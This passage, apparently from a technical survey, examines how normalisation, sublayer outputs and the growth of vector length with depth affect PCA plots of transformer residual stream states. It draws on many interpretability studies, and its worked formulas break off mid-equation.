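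Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, describes how the gain and bias change the geometry. The gain stretches the sphere along the coordinate axes and tilts the hyperplane. Before the model adds the bias, every output is perpendicular to the vector $(1/\gamma_1,\dots,1/\gamma_d)$, provided no gain is zero. LayerNorm therefore removes one of the $d$ dimensions. The small constant in the denominator also pulls the outputs slightly inside the surface. With the usual value of $10^{-5}$ and 4096 coordinates, an input of length 0.2 gives an output about 30 percent too short, but an input of length 12, the average in Llama-3-8B, gives an output of almost full length.

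Subtracting the mean removes one dimension in 4096, and the angles to $\mathbf 1$ that Gupta and colleagues measured suggest that raw states usually vary little along it. In six models, the average angle was close to 90 degrees and the standard deviation was below 2 degrees (0.15 in the two Llama models), so few tokens were far from a right angle. In GPT-2 XL, the exception, subtracting the mean turns a typical raw state by about 11 degrees and removes about 4 percent of its squared length. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the step is redundant. They also point out that two random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a large component along $\mathbf 1$ would have been surprising.

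For most models, then, dividing by length and normalising without gain give nearly the same plot, and the larger difference comes from the gain. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, leave LayerNorm out of their analysis, arguing that it changes only magnitudes, not directions. That is true of RMSNorm without gain and nearly true of LayerNorm without gain, but the rotations that Gupta and colleagues measured show that it is false of the full operation with gain.

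The gain can also reintroduce differences in length. If $\hat x$ is the raw state divided by its length, the output of RMSNorm has length $\sqrt d\,\lVert\gamma\odot\hat x\rVert$, which is large when the state's large coordinates coincide with the large gains. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in Qwen3-4B. In the early layers, the normalised state at the first position was about as long as those elsewhere, but just before the MLP in layer 7 it was much longer. RMSNorm without gain would have made all the states equally long, so the gain accounts for the whole difference. Normalising states before running PCA may therefore still leave an outlier in length.

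### Which gain to use

Llama-3-8B has 65 normalisations, two in each of its 32 blocks and one before the unembedding, and each has its own gain. The next block's attention sublayer applies one gain to the raw state, and its MLP applies another after the model has added the attention output. The output gain acts on the last raw state, but researchers often apply it to earlier ones too, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. One raw state therefore has at least three normalised versions.

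These versions can give three different plots. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the states without gain and $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix with the gains on its diagonal, the covariance with gain is

$$
C_\gamma = \Gamma\, C\,\Gamma .
$$

Suppose the states have variance 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no covariance. An attention gain of $(1,1)$ leaves the variances unchanged, so PC1 is the first coordinate. An MLP gain of $(0.5,2)$ changes the variances to 1 and 4, so PC1 is the second coordinate. An output gain of $(1,2)$ makes both variances 4, so all directions have equal variance and PC1 is arbitrary.

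Gupta and colleagues found that, in two trained models, the normalisation before the MLP rotated states more than the one before attention did. The rotations were 29 and 11 degrees respectively in Pythia-6.9B, and 25 and 20 degrees in Llama-3-8B. The attention output that the model adds between the two normalisations may explain part of the difference.

It is tempting to say that the version with gain must be the right one because the sublayer actually reads it. But the gain is not a fixed property of what the model computes. A linear layer follows each normalisation, and if $W$ is its weight matrix, then

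$$
W(\gamma\odot z) = (W\Gamma)\,z ,
$$

where $z$ is the normalised state without gain. One can multiply the gain into the weights, set it to one, and get exactly the same predictions. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, has an option that does this, and that it also folds in the mean subtraction and the bias. Two analysts could load the same model, save "the normalised state" at the same place, and get different principal components because only one of them had used the option.

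*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) leaves the gain out of its equations for this reason. Leaving it out is also the better default for a plot, because the result does not depend on how the weights are stored and the same rule applies at every depth. With the gain included, a path through the layers would mix changes in the state with changes in the gain. Including the gain makes sense when the question concerns one particular sublayer, but it is only a first step, because the weight matrices that follow stretch the space again. Measuring the distances that matter to one attention head requires including that head's weights too.

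### When tokens share a large coordinate

Normalisation can nearly erase a difference between two tokens. The raw states $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are 2 apart. Division by length turns them into $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$, which are 1.41 apart. The raw states $(100,1)$ and $(100,-1)$ are also 2 apart, but after division by length they are only 0.02 apart. In general,

$$
\left\lVert \frac{(c,1)}{\sqrt{c^2+1}}-\frac{(c,-1)}{\sqrt{c^2+1}}\right\rVert = \frac{2}{\sqrt{c^2+1}},
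$$

so the larger the coordinate $c$ that the tokens share, the closer together they end up. RMSNorm without gain multiplies both distances by $\sqrt 2$ and leaves their ratio alone. (LayerNorm needs more than two coordinates to make the same point, since subtracting the mean from a pair of numbers leaves only a line.)

Defenders of normalised states can accept this result, because the next sublayer does receive two almost identical vectors. Its weights would have to be about 70 times as large for it to respond to their difference as strongly as it does to the difference in the first pair. A plot of the raw states would show the same distance between the vectors in each pair, suggesting that the sublayer could distinguish them equally well.

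Tokens with massive activations come close to the second pair. Sun and colleagues studied them in Llama and Qwen models and found that, once the extreme values have appeared, most blocks add amounts to those coordinates that are two to three orders of magnitude smaller. RMSNorm then turns the states of these tokens into vectors with a few large entries that hardly vary. Shi and colleagues likewise found that the direction of the first token's state in Qwen3-4B stayed almost the same across different inputs. They argue that the gain does little to change this, because it mostly enlarges coordinates that are already dominant. In a plot of normalised states, such tokens should form a tight cluster. (What they do to PC1 is a matter for a later section.)

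The small differences are still in the raw state, however, and can become visible again. Sun and colleagues found that one or a few blocks near the end of the network cancel the massive activations by adding extreme values of the opposite sign. If a sublayer adds $(-99,0)$ to both $(100,1)$ and $(100,-1)$, they become $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and after division by length they are again 1.41 apart. A plot of normalised states from the middle of the network shows what the sublayers there receive, but it can miss differences that the stream carries to later layers.

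### Information in the length

Normalisation also discards the length of the raw state, which may carry information, such as a token's role. Many attention heads direct a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, and that token's raw state tends to be very long. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that the norm of the first token's state in GPT-2 Medium jumps from about 500 to 3600 at the attention sublayer of layer 3, making it close to ten times as long as the states at other positions.

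The same paper gives some reason to think that the role does not depend mainly on the length. Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 models with a fixed average, one normalisation at a time, with further training in between. In the resulting GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm stayed between about 300 and 500 at every layer, yet the share of heads that put at least 30 percent of their attention on it fell only from 55 to 45 percent. The model may have learned a substitute during the extra training. The findings on direction also suggest that a normalised plot can still pick out these tokens, since their states point in a distinctive and stable direction.

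The objection is stronger when it concerns later additions, which turn a short raw state further than a long one, as the previous section showed. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves a bound on $J$, the matrix of derivatives of RMSNorm's output with respect to its input $x$:

$$
\lVert J\rVert \le \frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} .
$$

The paper uses the bound to study how gradients flow back through the network during training, but the same matrix also describes how a small addition to the raw state changes the normalised one. If the largest gain is 2 and the raw state has a root mean square of 10, a small addition of length 1 moves the normalised state by at most about 0.2. If the root mean square is 100, the limit is about 0.02. A normalised plot doesn't show this difference, so the analyst would have to record the raw lengths separately and show them, for example,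 by colour.

At a single depth, the effect of normalising depends on how much the lengths vary from token to token. If they were all equal, normalisation without gain would only change the scale of the plot. Heimersheim reports that the standard deviation of the stream varies little between inputs, apart from the first token and the markers that separate texts. The figures from Gupta and colleagues, which include exceptional tokens, differ widely between models. The standard deviation of the raw norm was about 5 percent of its mean in GPT-Neo 1.3B, 26 percent in Llama-3-8B and 44 percent in Llama-2-7B. When Ning and colleagues plotted the average raw state at each sequence position, converting to unit length made almost no visible difference for GPT-2 and made the LLaMa plots slightly clearer.

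At one depth, with the exceptional tokens left out, raw states and normalised states without gain will often give similar pictures. This is less likely when several depths are pooled, because raw norms then differ much more. Ning and colleagues use unit-length states in that case too.

### Splitting a normalised state into parts

The raw state is a sum of sublayer outputs, but the normalised state is not the sum of the normalised outputs. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ already have length 1, so the sum of their normalised versions is $(1,1)$, but normalising that sum gives about $(0.71,0.71)$. An analyst who plots normalised states therefore seems unable to break a point down into contributions from individual sublayers.

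The standard reply is to hold the scale fixed at the value it took in the actual run. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this by treating LayerNorm's standard deviation as a constant. For RMSNorm, write $s$ for the observed root mean square of $h^\ell$. Then

$$
\gamma\odot\frac{h^{\ell}}{s} = \gamma\odot\frac{h^{0}}{s} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\gamma\odot\frac{a^{k}}{s}+\gamma\odot\frac{m^{k}}{s}\right).
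$$

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of each part's coordinates from that part, and its bias becomes a separate term. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same step at the output to write the next-token scores as a sum of contributions from the embedding, the attention sublayers and the MLPs.

The equation is exact and PCA is linear, so one can draw each term as an arrow in a plot of normalised states. The length of each arrow depends on the token's scale. If an attention sublayer adds the same vector to two raw states, and one has ten times the root mean square of the other, the arrow for the larger state will be a tenth as long. This fairly reflects how much of the normalised state the addition makes up.

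What the fixed scale leaves out is that every part helps to determine $s$. If a sublayer had added nothing, $s$ would have been different and every other arrow would have changed length. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out the consequence for an attention head with nothing after it except the final normalisation and the unembedding. Let $S$ be the scale in the original run and $S'$ the scale once they have replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. The score of the correct next token changes by

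$$
\Delta\,\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D ,
$$

where $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's own contribution at the fixed scale. Suppose the score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S' = 1.02$. The fixed scale predicts a drop of 0.5. The formula gives $0.02\times 15 - 1.02\times 0.5 = -0.21$, less than half as much, because everything that remains has grown by 2 percent.

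The scale usually does shrink. Rushing and Nanda tested one head of Pythia-160M on the 2 percent of tokens where it contributed most to the correct score, and $S/S'$ was above one for 91 percent of them. They suggest that a head's output often points the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the total. Earlier work had found that models partly compensate when researchers remove a component. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the change of scale may account for about 30 percent of that compensation.

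Estimating an attention head's effect with a fixed LayerNorm scale can produce large errors. Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates with the true effects for every head in GPT-2 Small, on a thousand sequences of 512 tokens. The estimates were off by 49 percent of the average true effect, with a confidence interval from 30 to 66 percent. In the version trained to work without LayerNorm's division, the estimates matched the true effects exactly because the scale is constant.

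Heimersheim had earlier been less concerned about treating the LayerNorm scale as fixed. GPT-2 Small learned to work with fixed scales after a short period of further training, reaching a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same training but kept its LayerNorms. Heimersheim took this as evidence that holding the scale fixed probably does not hide important behaviour. But the original model broke down completely when all its scales were set to averages at once. The training result shows that a language model can learn to do without a separate scale for each token, but the original model may still use one.

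Some neurons act largely by changing the normalisation scale, so projecting at a fixed scale can miss much of their effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) examines "entropy neurons" in the last MLP, which add long vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. These vectors increase the length of the raw state, so the final normalisation divides everything by a larger number, all the scores shrink together, and the model becomes less confident without changing its top prediction. The paper reports an experiment that set neurons to their average activation on 25,600 tokens and measured the effect on the loss, with and without a fixed scale. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, the fixed scale missed much of the effect, and for some of them nearly all of it. For a hundred random neurons, it made no significant difference.

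These measurements are all of the final normalisation, so the errors at earlier ones may be larger or smaller. Where the scale matters, an analyst can avoid the approximation by running the model twice, with and without the component, and plotting both normalised states. For an entropy neuron, a fixed-scale arrow shows only the change in a direction that has no direct effect on the logits. The two normalised states also show the rest of the vector shrinking, which is how the neuron affects the prediction.

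## The case for projecting sublayer outputs

Most of a raw residual stream state is carried over from earlier in the network. After 20 blocks, the state at a token position is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of 40 sublayers, and the next sublayer adds one more vector. Plots of neighbouring layers therefore tend to look alike, whatever the layer between them does. The argument for plotting sublayer outputs instead is that they show what each layer adds.

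### How little one addition turns a state

Let $h$ be the raw state and $u$ the vector a sublayer adds to it. Write $\rho = \lVert u\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$ for their relative length and $c$ for the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine between the state before the addition and the state after it is

$$
\cos(h,\,h+u) = \frac{1+\rho c}{\sqrt{1+2\rho c+\rho^2}} .
$$

If $u$ is one tenth as long as $h$ and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between $h$ and $h + u$ is $1/\sqrt{1.01}$, or 0.995, so adding $u$ turns the state by only 5.7 degrees.

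The formula does not depend on which of the thousands of directions at right angles to $h$ the addition points in. Suppose two sublayers could add $u$ or $u'$ to the same state, each a tenth as long as $h$ and at right angles both to $h$ and to the other. The cosine between $u$ and $u'$ is 0, but the cosine between the states $h+u$ and $h+u'$ is $1/1.01$, about 0.990, which corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees.

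A PCA plot shows differences between tokens, so the argument depends on whether those differences carry over from one layer to the next. High cosines between states do not quite establish this. If all the raw states share one long vector, their cosines will be close to 1 even when the rest of each state varies a good deal, and PCA removes that vector when it subtracts the mean.

### The linearity result

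Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured this. They collected the raw states of many tokens at one layer as the rows of a matrix $X$, and the states of the same tokens at the next layer as the rows of $Y$. They subtracted the mean from each and scaled each matrix so that its squared entries sum to one, which gives $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. Their linearity score is

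$$
1-\min_{A}\,\lVert \tilde X A-\tilde Y\rVert^2 ,
$$

where $A$ can be any $d\times d$ matrix and the squared norm is the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means that a single linear map turns one layer's states exactly into the next layer's. In models such as GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM, the scores were around 0.99.

As with the continuity that Fernando and Guitchounts measured, the residual connection alone could produce such scores. Write $Y = X + U$, where $U$ holds the layer's updates with their mean subtracted. The identity map is one of the allowed choices of $A$ (up to scale), so

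$$
\text{score} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\lVert U\rVert^2}{\lVert X+U\rVert^2} .
$$

If the updates are a tenth the size of the states and uncorrelated with them, the right-hand side is $1-0.01/1.01 \approx 0.990$, regardless of what the updates contain.

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that block outputs had small norms compared with the residual stream. When they subtracted the inherited state and scored only what each layer had added, linearity fell considerably. They also trained small models with an extra penalty that pushed the states of successive layers towards a cosine similarity of 1. The states became more alike, which on its own would suggest that the layers were doing less, but what the layers added became less linear. They hypothesise that the layers made up for the lost variety with more nonlinear processing.

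The uniform 0.99 hides large differences between layers. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) fitted the best linear map (plus a constant) from input to output for every MLP in three small 12-block models, then measured the share of output variance each map explained on held-out tokens. In GPT-2, counting blocks from zero, the share was 0.996 in block 2, 0.65 in block 3 and 0.22 in block 8. Pythia-160m has the same size and activation function as GPT-2, but the share for its block 1 MLP was 0.45, compared with 0.95 in GPT-2. Replacing the block 1 MLP with its linear approximation did little damage to GPT-2's predictions and a great deal to Pythia's.

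Whipp's measure weights each output coordinate by its variance, so a map that fits a few high-variance coordinates well can score highly. In an early MLP of GPT-2, one coordinate had about 100 times the median variance. PCA on sublayer outputs has the same problem, and subtracting the inherited state does not remove it.

### How long the additions are and where they point

The one-tenth figure above is only an illustration. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems and divided the norm of each sublayer output by the norm of the state it is added to. The ratio held fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. The cosine similarity between neighbouring raw states was very high throughout,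 often close to 1, so they found the sublayer outputs more informative.

Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine between each contribution and the state it is added to. It was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half, and it turned positive again around the middle. They interpret a negative cosine as erasing existing features and a positive one as strengthening them. They add that if an output erases one feature and writes another, the cosine will show only the erasing, because new content at right angles to the state doesn't show up in it.

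A short contribution can still be important. When the same team skipped single layers, skipping one in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed and almost none on predictions for later tokens, but it affected the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. So in this model, the layers whose contributions are hardest to see in a plot of raw states still matter for the output. The pattern held in the other Llama 3.1 models they tested. In Qwen 3 models, the relative length of the contributions fell less in later layers, and in Qwen 3 32B the late layers mattered more than the early ones.

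Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On 16 million tokens of held-out text, they measured the absolute value of the cosine between each block's update and the incoming state. The updates were nearly at right angles to the state at every depth. They also trained linear maps to predict the next token from each layer's states. They used changes in those maps to divide each network into an early phase (on average 20 percent of the layers), a middle phase (59 percent) and a late phase (21 percent). The cosine was lowest in the middle phase in seven of the eight models and highest in the late phase in all eight.

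Near-orthogonality is not very surprising, because random directions in high-dimensional spaces are also nearly orthogonal. In 4096 dimensions, their average absolute cosine is about 0.012. Still, the finding means that most of an update changes the state's direction and little of it changes the length, and the argument for plotting outputs relies on this.

Lombardo and colleagues also measured effective rank, which expresses how many directions a set of vectors fills. If the matrix of vectors has singular values $\sigma_i$, and $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$ is each one's share of their sum, then

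$$
\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).
$$

Effective rank is higher when the singular values are more equal, so two equal values give 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. The effective rank of the raw states rose through the early phase and then levelled off, although it dipped modestly in the middle phase of one small model. The effective rank of the updates peaked in the middle phase in all eight models and fell in the late phase in seven of them. The norm of the updates grew up to tenfold over the late phase.

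A two-dimensional plot of the updates will probably leave out the most in the middle of the network, where the updates fill the most directions. It should do better in the last layers, which add long vectors in relatively few directions. But late updates also change the raw state most visibly, so the analyst has less need for a separate plot there.

### A disagreement about direction

He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, came to a different view of the angle between updates and states. They split each update into a part along the state and a part perpendicular to it,

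$$
u = \alpha h + u_\perp,\qquad \alpha=\frac{u\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert^2},
\qquad\text{so that}\qquad h+u=(1+\alpha)h+u_\perp .
$$

The parallel part $\alpha h$ only rescales the state, while the perpendicular part $u_\perp$ turns it. The paper tracks the ratio of the two parts' lengths at three layers in each of two Qwen3 models during text generation. It describes the parallel parts as substantial and persistent, and the rest of the paper examines why a network would use so many parameters for rescaling.

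The ratio in this study and the cosine in the study by Lombardo and colleagues are two forms of the same quantity. If the absolute cosine is $|c|$, the ratio is $|c|/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. A cosine of 0.1 gives a ratio of 0.10, a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.58, and above a cosine of about 0.71 the parallel part is longer than the perpendicular part. Some of the disagreement may therefore be over wording, because one team could call a cosine of 0.3 nearly orthogonal while the other calls the equivalent ratio, 0.31, substantial. The studies may also differ in what they found, since they have no model in common and one used generated text while the other used ordinary documents.

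The results also depend on how each study averages. Csordás and colleagues averaged signed cosines, so positive and negative values partly cancel, and the average can be near zero even when outputs have large parallel parts of both signs. Lombardo and colleagues averaged absolute values, which avoids this but cannot distinguish strengthening from erasing. An analyst who plans to plot outputs can resolve this for their own model by computing $\alpha$ for every token, which takes one dot product each.

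### How much of an addition is new

Subtracting the inherited state leaves what the layer added, but the layer may have computed that addition from the inherited state alone. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) tests how well a token's state at one layer predicts its state at the next, using DistilGPT2, four Pythia models and two Mamba models, which process sequences without attention. For each token, Yoo found the 64 most similar states at the same layer, fitted a simple map from those states to their next-layer states, and applied it to the token. The map takes only the token's own state as input, so it cannot reproduce what attention brings in from other positions.

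The predicted update was almost parallel to the true one, with cosines close to 1. The map's error often pointed more than 60 degrees away from the predicted update. Yoo then replaced the real state with the predicted one and let the model continue. The larger the map's error for a token, the more the model's output changed. The average rank correlation between error size and output change was 0.80 to 0.91 in the Pythia models and 0.61 and 0.87 in the Mamba models, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2.

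This is consistent with the finding that updates are nearly orthogonal to states. If a layer turns every state by 5.7 degrees in a fixed plane, it adds $(0, 0.1)$ to $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. Each addition is at right angles to its state and entirely predictable from it. If Yoo's result holds, PCA on updates will mostly show the predictable part, and the part that depends on other tokens may again be too small to affect the first two axes, even though the inherited state has been subtracted.

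The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear. A worse approximation of a state will usually disturb the output more, whatever the error consists of. Least squares also tends to leave errors at right angles to the fit, so some of the angular separation comes from the method. In one of the paper's comparisons, the linear maps missed the next state by an average of 41 percent, which is hard to reconcile with nearly perfect alignment unless the updates were very long. Yoo acknowledges that the leftover error depends on the type of map and does not equate it with the work of attention.

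### Additions that do not last

The main objection to plotting sublayer outputs is that a later sublayer may cancel an output, or the output may do little more than rescale what is already in the residual stream. The plot can then show a clear pattern that has no counterpart in the residual stream a few layers later.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues that whatever the model writes into the stream remains there at every later depth, in the same coordinates, and that only the other content in the stream changes. This is correct in the sense that every sublayer output remains a term in the sum. But later sublayers receive only the total, so if one attention sublayer adds $a$ and a later one adds $-0.9a$, the sublayers after that receive only $0.1a$.

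Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, documented such a case in a small model with four layers and eight attention heads per layer. To follow a component's output $b$ through the network, they computed the share of it that is present in a later state $x$,

$$
\mathrm{PR}(x,b)=\frac{x\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.
$$

For one head in the first layer, this ratio rose from about 0 to about 1 when the head wrote its output. It stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 at the third layer's attention sublayer. Six of the eight heads in that sublayer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7 percent of the earlier head's output.

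Two vectors might point in opposite directions by coincidence, so the team also tested for a causal link. They removed the early head's output from the input that the erasing heads copy from and left everything else alone. The ratio after the third layer's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to what the early head had written.

The erasure made the results of a common method of interpretation misleading. Researchers often multiply a component's output directly by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it favours. By this measure, the early head helped the model to choose "bottom" over "top" after a phrase about a cupboard. But when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text, its apparent contribution stayed the same, so the head could not have been using the sentence. A scatter plot of the head's outputs would be just as misleading if read as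 showing what reaches the prediction, though it would still be a fair picture of what was available to the second layer and the attention heads of the third.

This is one head in one small model, but a milder form of cancellation is widespread. Patrawala and colleagues reported in 2025 that the average cosine between one layer's update and the next was about −0.2 in five of seven model families. If both updates have the same length, the second removes about a fifth of the first. Patrawala and colleagues interpreted this as layers adding candidate features and the following layers removing the unsuitable ones.

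*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) traces the effect to a less selective mechanism in gated MLPs, which many recent models use. Each neuron in these MLPs multiplies its signal by a gate, and the usual gate functions are slightly negative, rather than zero, when the gate is closed. A neuron that writes in roughly the direction it reads therefore subtracts a little of that direction whenever its gate is closed, and most gates are closed at any one token. Added up over all neurons, this shrinks an average direction in the MLP's input by 15 to 46 percent, depending on the model.

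In all ten gated models, the MLP damped the previous layer's contribution less than it damped the same layer's contribution at a different token, so the damping is not specific to the previous layer's contribution. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function. The average cosine between successive updates rose from −0.184 to +0.021, compared with −0.170 after the same training with the gate function unchanged. Damping does not always produce net cancellation, because a layer may add more along the previous update than its MLP removes. Two models that split their MLPs into many "experts" showed no net cancellation.

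The shrinkage varies widely around the average from one direction to another, and between a fifth and a third of directions grow. A plot of a single layer's outputs therefore shows the surviving pattern at the wrong size and probably distorts its shape somewhat. A simple check is to compute Janiak and colleagues' ratio for each plotted output at the later depth of interest and colour the points by the share that remains.

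Rescaling is easier to deal with. For a pre-norm block with RMSNorm (ignoring the small constant in its denominator), and as long as $\alpha > -1$,

$$
\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h+u)=\mathrm{RMSNorm}\!\left(h+\frac{u_\perp}{1+\alpha}\right).
$$

The next sublayer thus receives the same input as if the parallel part were missing and the perpendicular part slightly rescaled. Plotting $u_\perp/(1+\alpha)$ instead of $u$ removes the rescaling from the plot and keeps everything that can affect the next sublayer.

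Experiments by He and colleagues support treating the parallel and perpendicular parts of a sublayer output differently. In Qwen3-1.7B, they multiplied one part of every sublayer output by a constant and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Even small changes to the perpendicular part raised perplexity steeply, and removing that part from the MLP outputs raised it into the millions. Changes to the parallel part did much less harm, though more in MLP outputs than in attention outputs. The parallel part still matters, because it changes the length of the state and therefore how far later additions turn it. But models can learn to do without it in attention. When the team trained models from scratch with the parallel part of every attention output removed, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose slightly, by 0.3 points at 1.4 billion parameters and 0.7 points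 at 2.7 billion.

### Counting characters

Explaining one of the best-understood shapes in a language model requires both sublayer outputs and raw states. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published by Anthropic in October 2025, examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line already contains.

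The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the raw states after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95 percent of the variance in the 150 averages. The counts lay in order along a helix-like curve in the first three components. The model uses this subspace. Removing it harmed predictions mainly where the next token was a line break, and replacing a state's position in it with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

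The raw states show the curve but not how the model builds it. To study that, Gurnee and colleagues plotted the average output of each important attention head in the first layer for every character count. The outputs of a layer's heads add up to the attention sublayer's output. Each head's outputs lay almost on a straight line, and only the sum across heads was curved. The outputs of five of these heads were enough to predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Using 11 heads from the first two layers raised this to 0.97.

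A toy example shows how straight lines can add up to a curve. Suppose one head's output moves steadily from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ as the count goes from 0 to 50 and then stops. Another head's output stays at $(0,0)$ until 50 and then moves to $(0,1)$ as the count reaches 100. Each output traces a straight line, but their sum goes from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and then turns and goes to $(1,1)$. The real heads work similarly. Each head attends to the line break for a certain number of tokens after it, and then spreads its attention over the tokens since the break. The heads switch at different points in the line.

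The bend helps the model keep 150 counts apart. If the counts lay on a single straight line, the model would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. Normalisation would make this worse, because points on a straight line span at most 180 degrees once rescaled to equal length, however far apart they were. A curve in six dimensions separates the counts by direction while keeping their lengths similar.

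The same thing happens when the model estimates how many characters remain before the line is full. The outputs of three heads in one layer each lie almost along a line, in a plane that captures 92 percent of the variance. One head's outputs are similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so they cannot distinguish the two cases. The other two heads' outputs vary most over different ranges, and the sum of all three spaces the values evenly. Even a plot of the whole attention sublayer's output would not show what each head contributes.

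To get axes for the head plots, the researchers trained probes on the residual stream to recognise each character count and ran PCA on the probes' weights. They then projected the head outputs onto the resulting components. Running PCA on each head's outputs separately would have found that head's line, but the axes would have differed between heads, so the plots couldn't have shown how the lines fit together. On shared axes, the projected outputs add up to the projection of their sum.

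The clean curves are averages over many prompts, and single states are much noisier. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) projected the states of individual tokens at layer 5 of a language model onto an idealised helix, for counts from 20 to 300, and the helix accounted for only 18 percent of their variance. The idealised shape and the wider range of counts may explain some of the shortfall, but the state of any one token probably won't lie close to the curve.

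## Whether to keep or remove the growth of vector length with depth

Each of the character-count curves comes from a single layer. Showing how states change over the whole network requires plotting several depths together, but the norm of the raw states usually grows from block to block. Because PCA works with squared distances, the long vectors of the late layers can determine the axes almost entirely.

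### How fast the norm grows

In 2023, researchers ran dozens of short texts through the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL and recorded the norm of the raw state at every position and depth. GPT-4 had written most of the texts to resemble GPT-2 XL's training data. The norm grew by about 4.5 percent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, excluding the first position, where the norm is extreme.

In most of the other open models measured, the norm also grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. The exceptions included the smallest models, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 Small, where the growth rate rose with depth, and some models from the research group EleutherAI, where the norm fell over part of the network.

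Newer models vary just as much. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, found that the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers they analysed. They also give growth factors per layer of 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326. The last probably applies to only a short run of layers, because over all 36 blocks of Qwen3-8B it would multiply the norm by about 26,000. Csordás and colleagues observed that in Llama 3.1 70B the residual stream grew rapidly and the sublayer outputs grew more slowly.

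Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, report that vector length grows from 9.26 to 941.86 in Llama-3.2-1B, a factor of about 100. But they place the second figure at layer 31, and that model has only 16 blocks, so the numbers may belong to a different model.

This spread is too wide to correct for growth using a standard rate, so the analyst has to measure the average norm at each depth in the model being studied.

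### Why it grows

One explanation, proposed with the GPT-2 XL measurements, is that growth helps the model get rid of old content. To delete a vector from the stream, a sublayer has to add the vector's exact negative, but it receives only a normalised copy of the state. The raw states $(3,4)$ and $(30,40)$ give it the same input, yet removing the second coordinate requires adding $(0,-4)$ to the first and $(0,-40)$ to the second. The sublayer can instead outweigh old content by writing new content in slightly longer vectors, which does not require knowing the length so precisely.

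The researchers did not test this idea directly, but they found that the growth is largely built into the weights. In the attention sublayers, the matrices that turn a normalised state into an output grew with depth at about the same rate as the real outputs. When the researchers fed the MLPs random vectors of a fixed length, the outputs from layers 30 to 43 also grew at the same rate as the real ones. However, the random inputs produced much longer outputs than real text does, and the individual MLP weight matrices did not grow at the expected rate. Instead, the share of active neurons rose, at least from layer 5 to about layer 20.

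But deletion can't be as hard as this explanation suggests. Janiak and colleagues found that attention heads can erase most of what an earlier head wrote. Late blocks can also cancel massive activations. A model can learn to predict the scale when the states are regular enough.

A later argument is that the norm would grow even if growth had no use. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, consider $L$ layers that each add an independent random vector $v_k$ of length 1. On average the cross terms vanish, so

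$$
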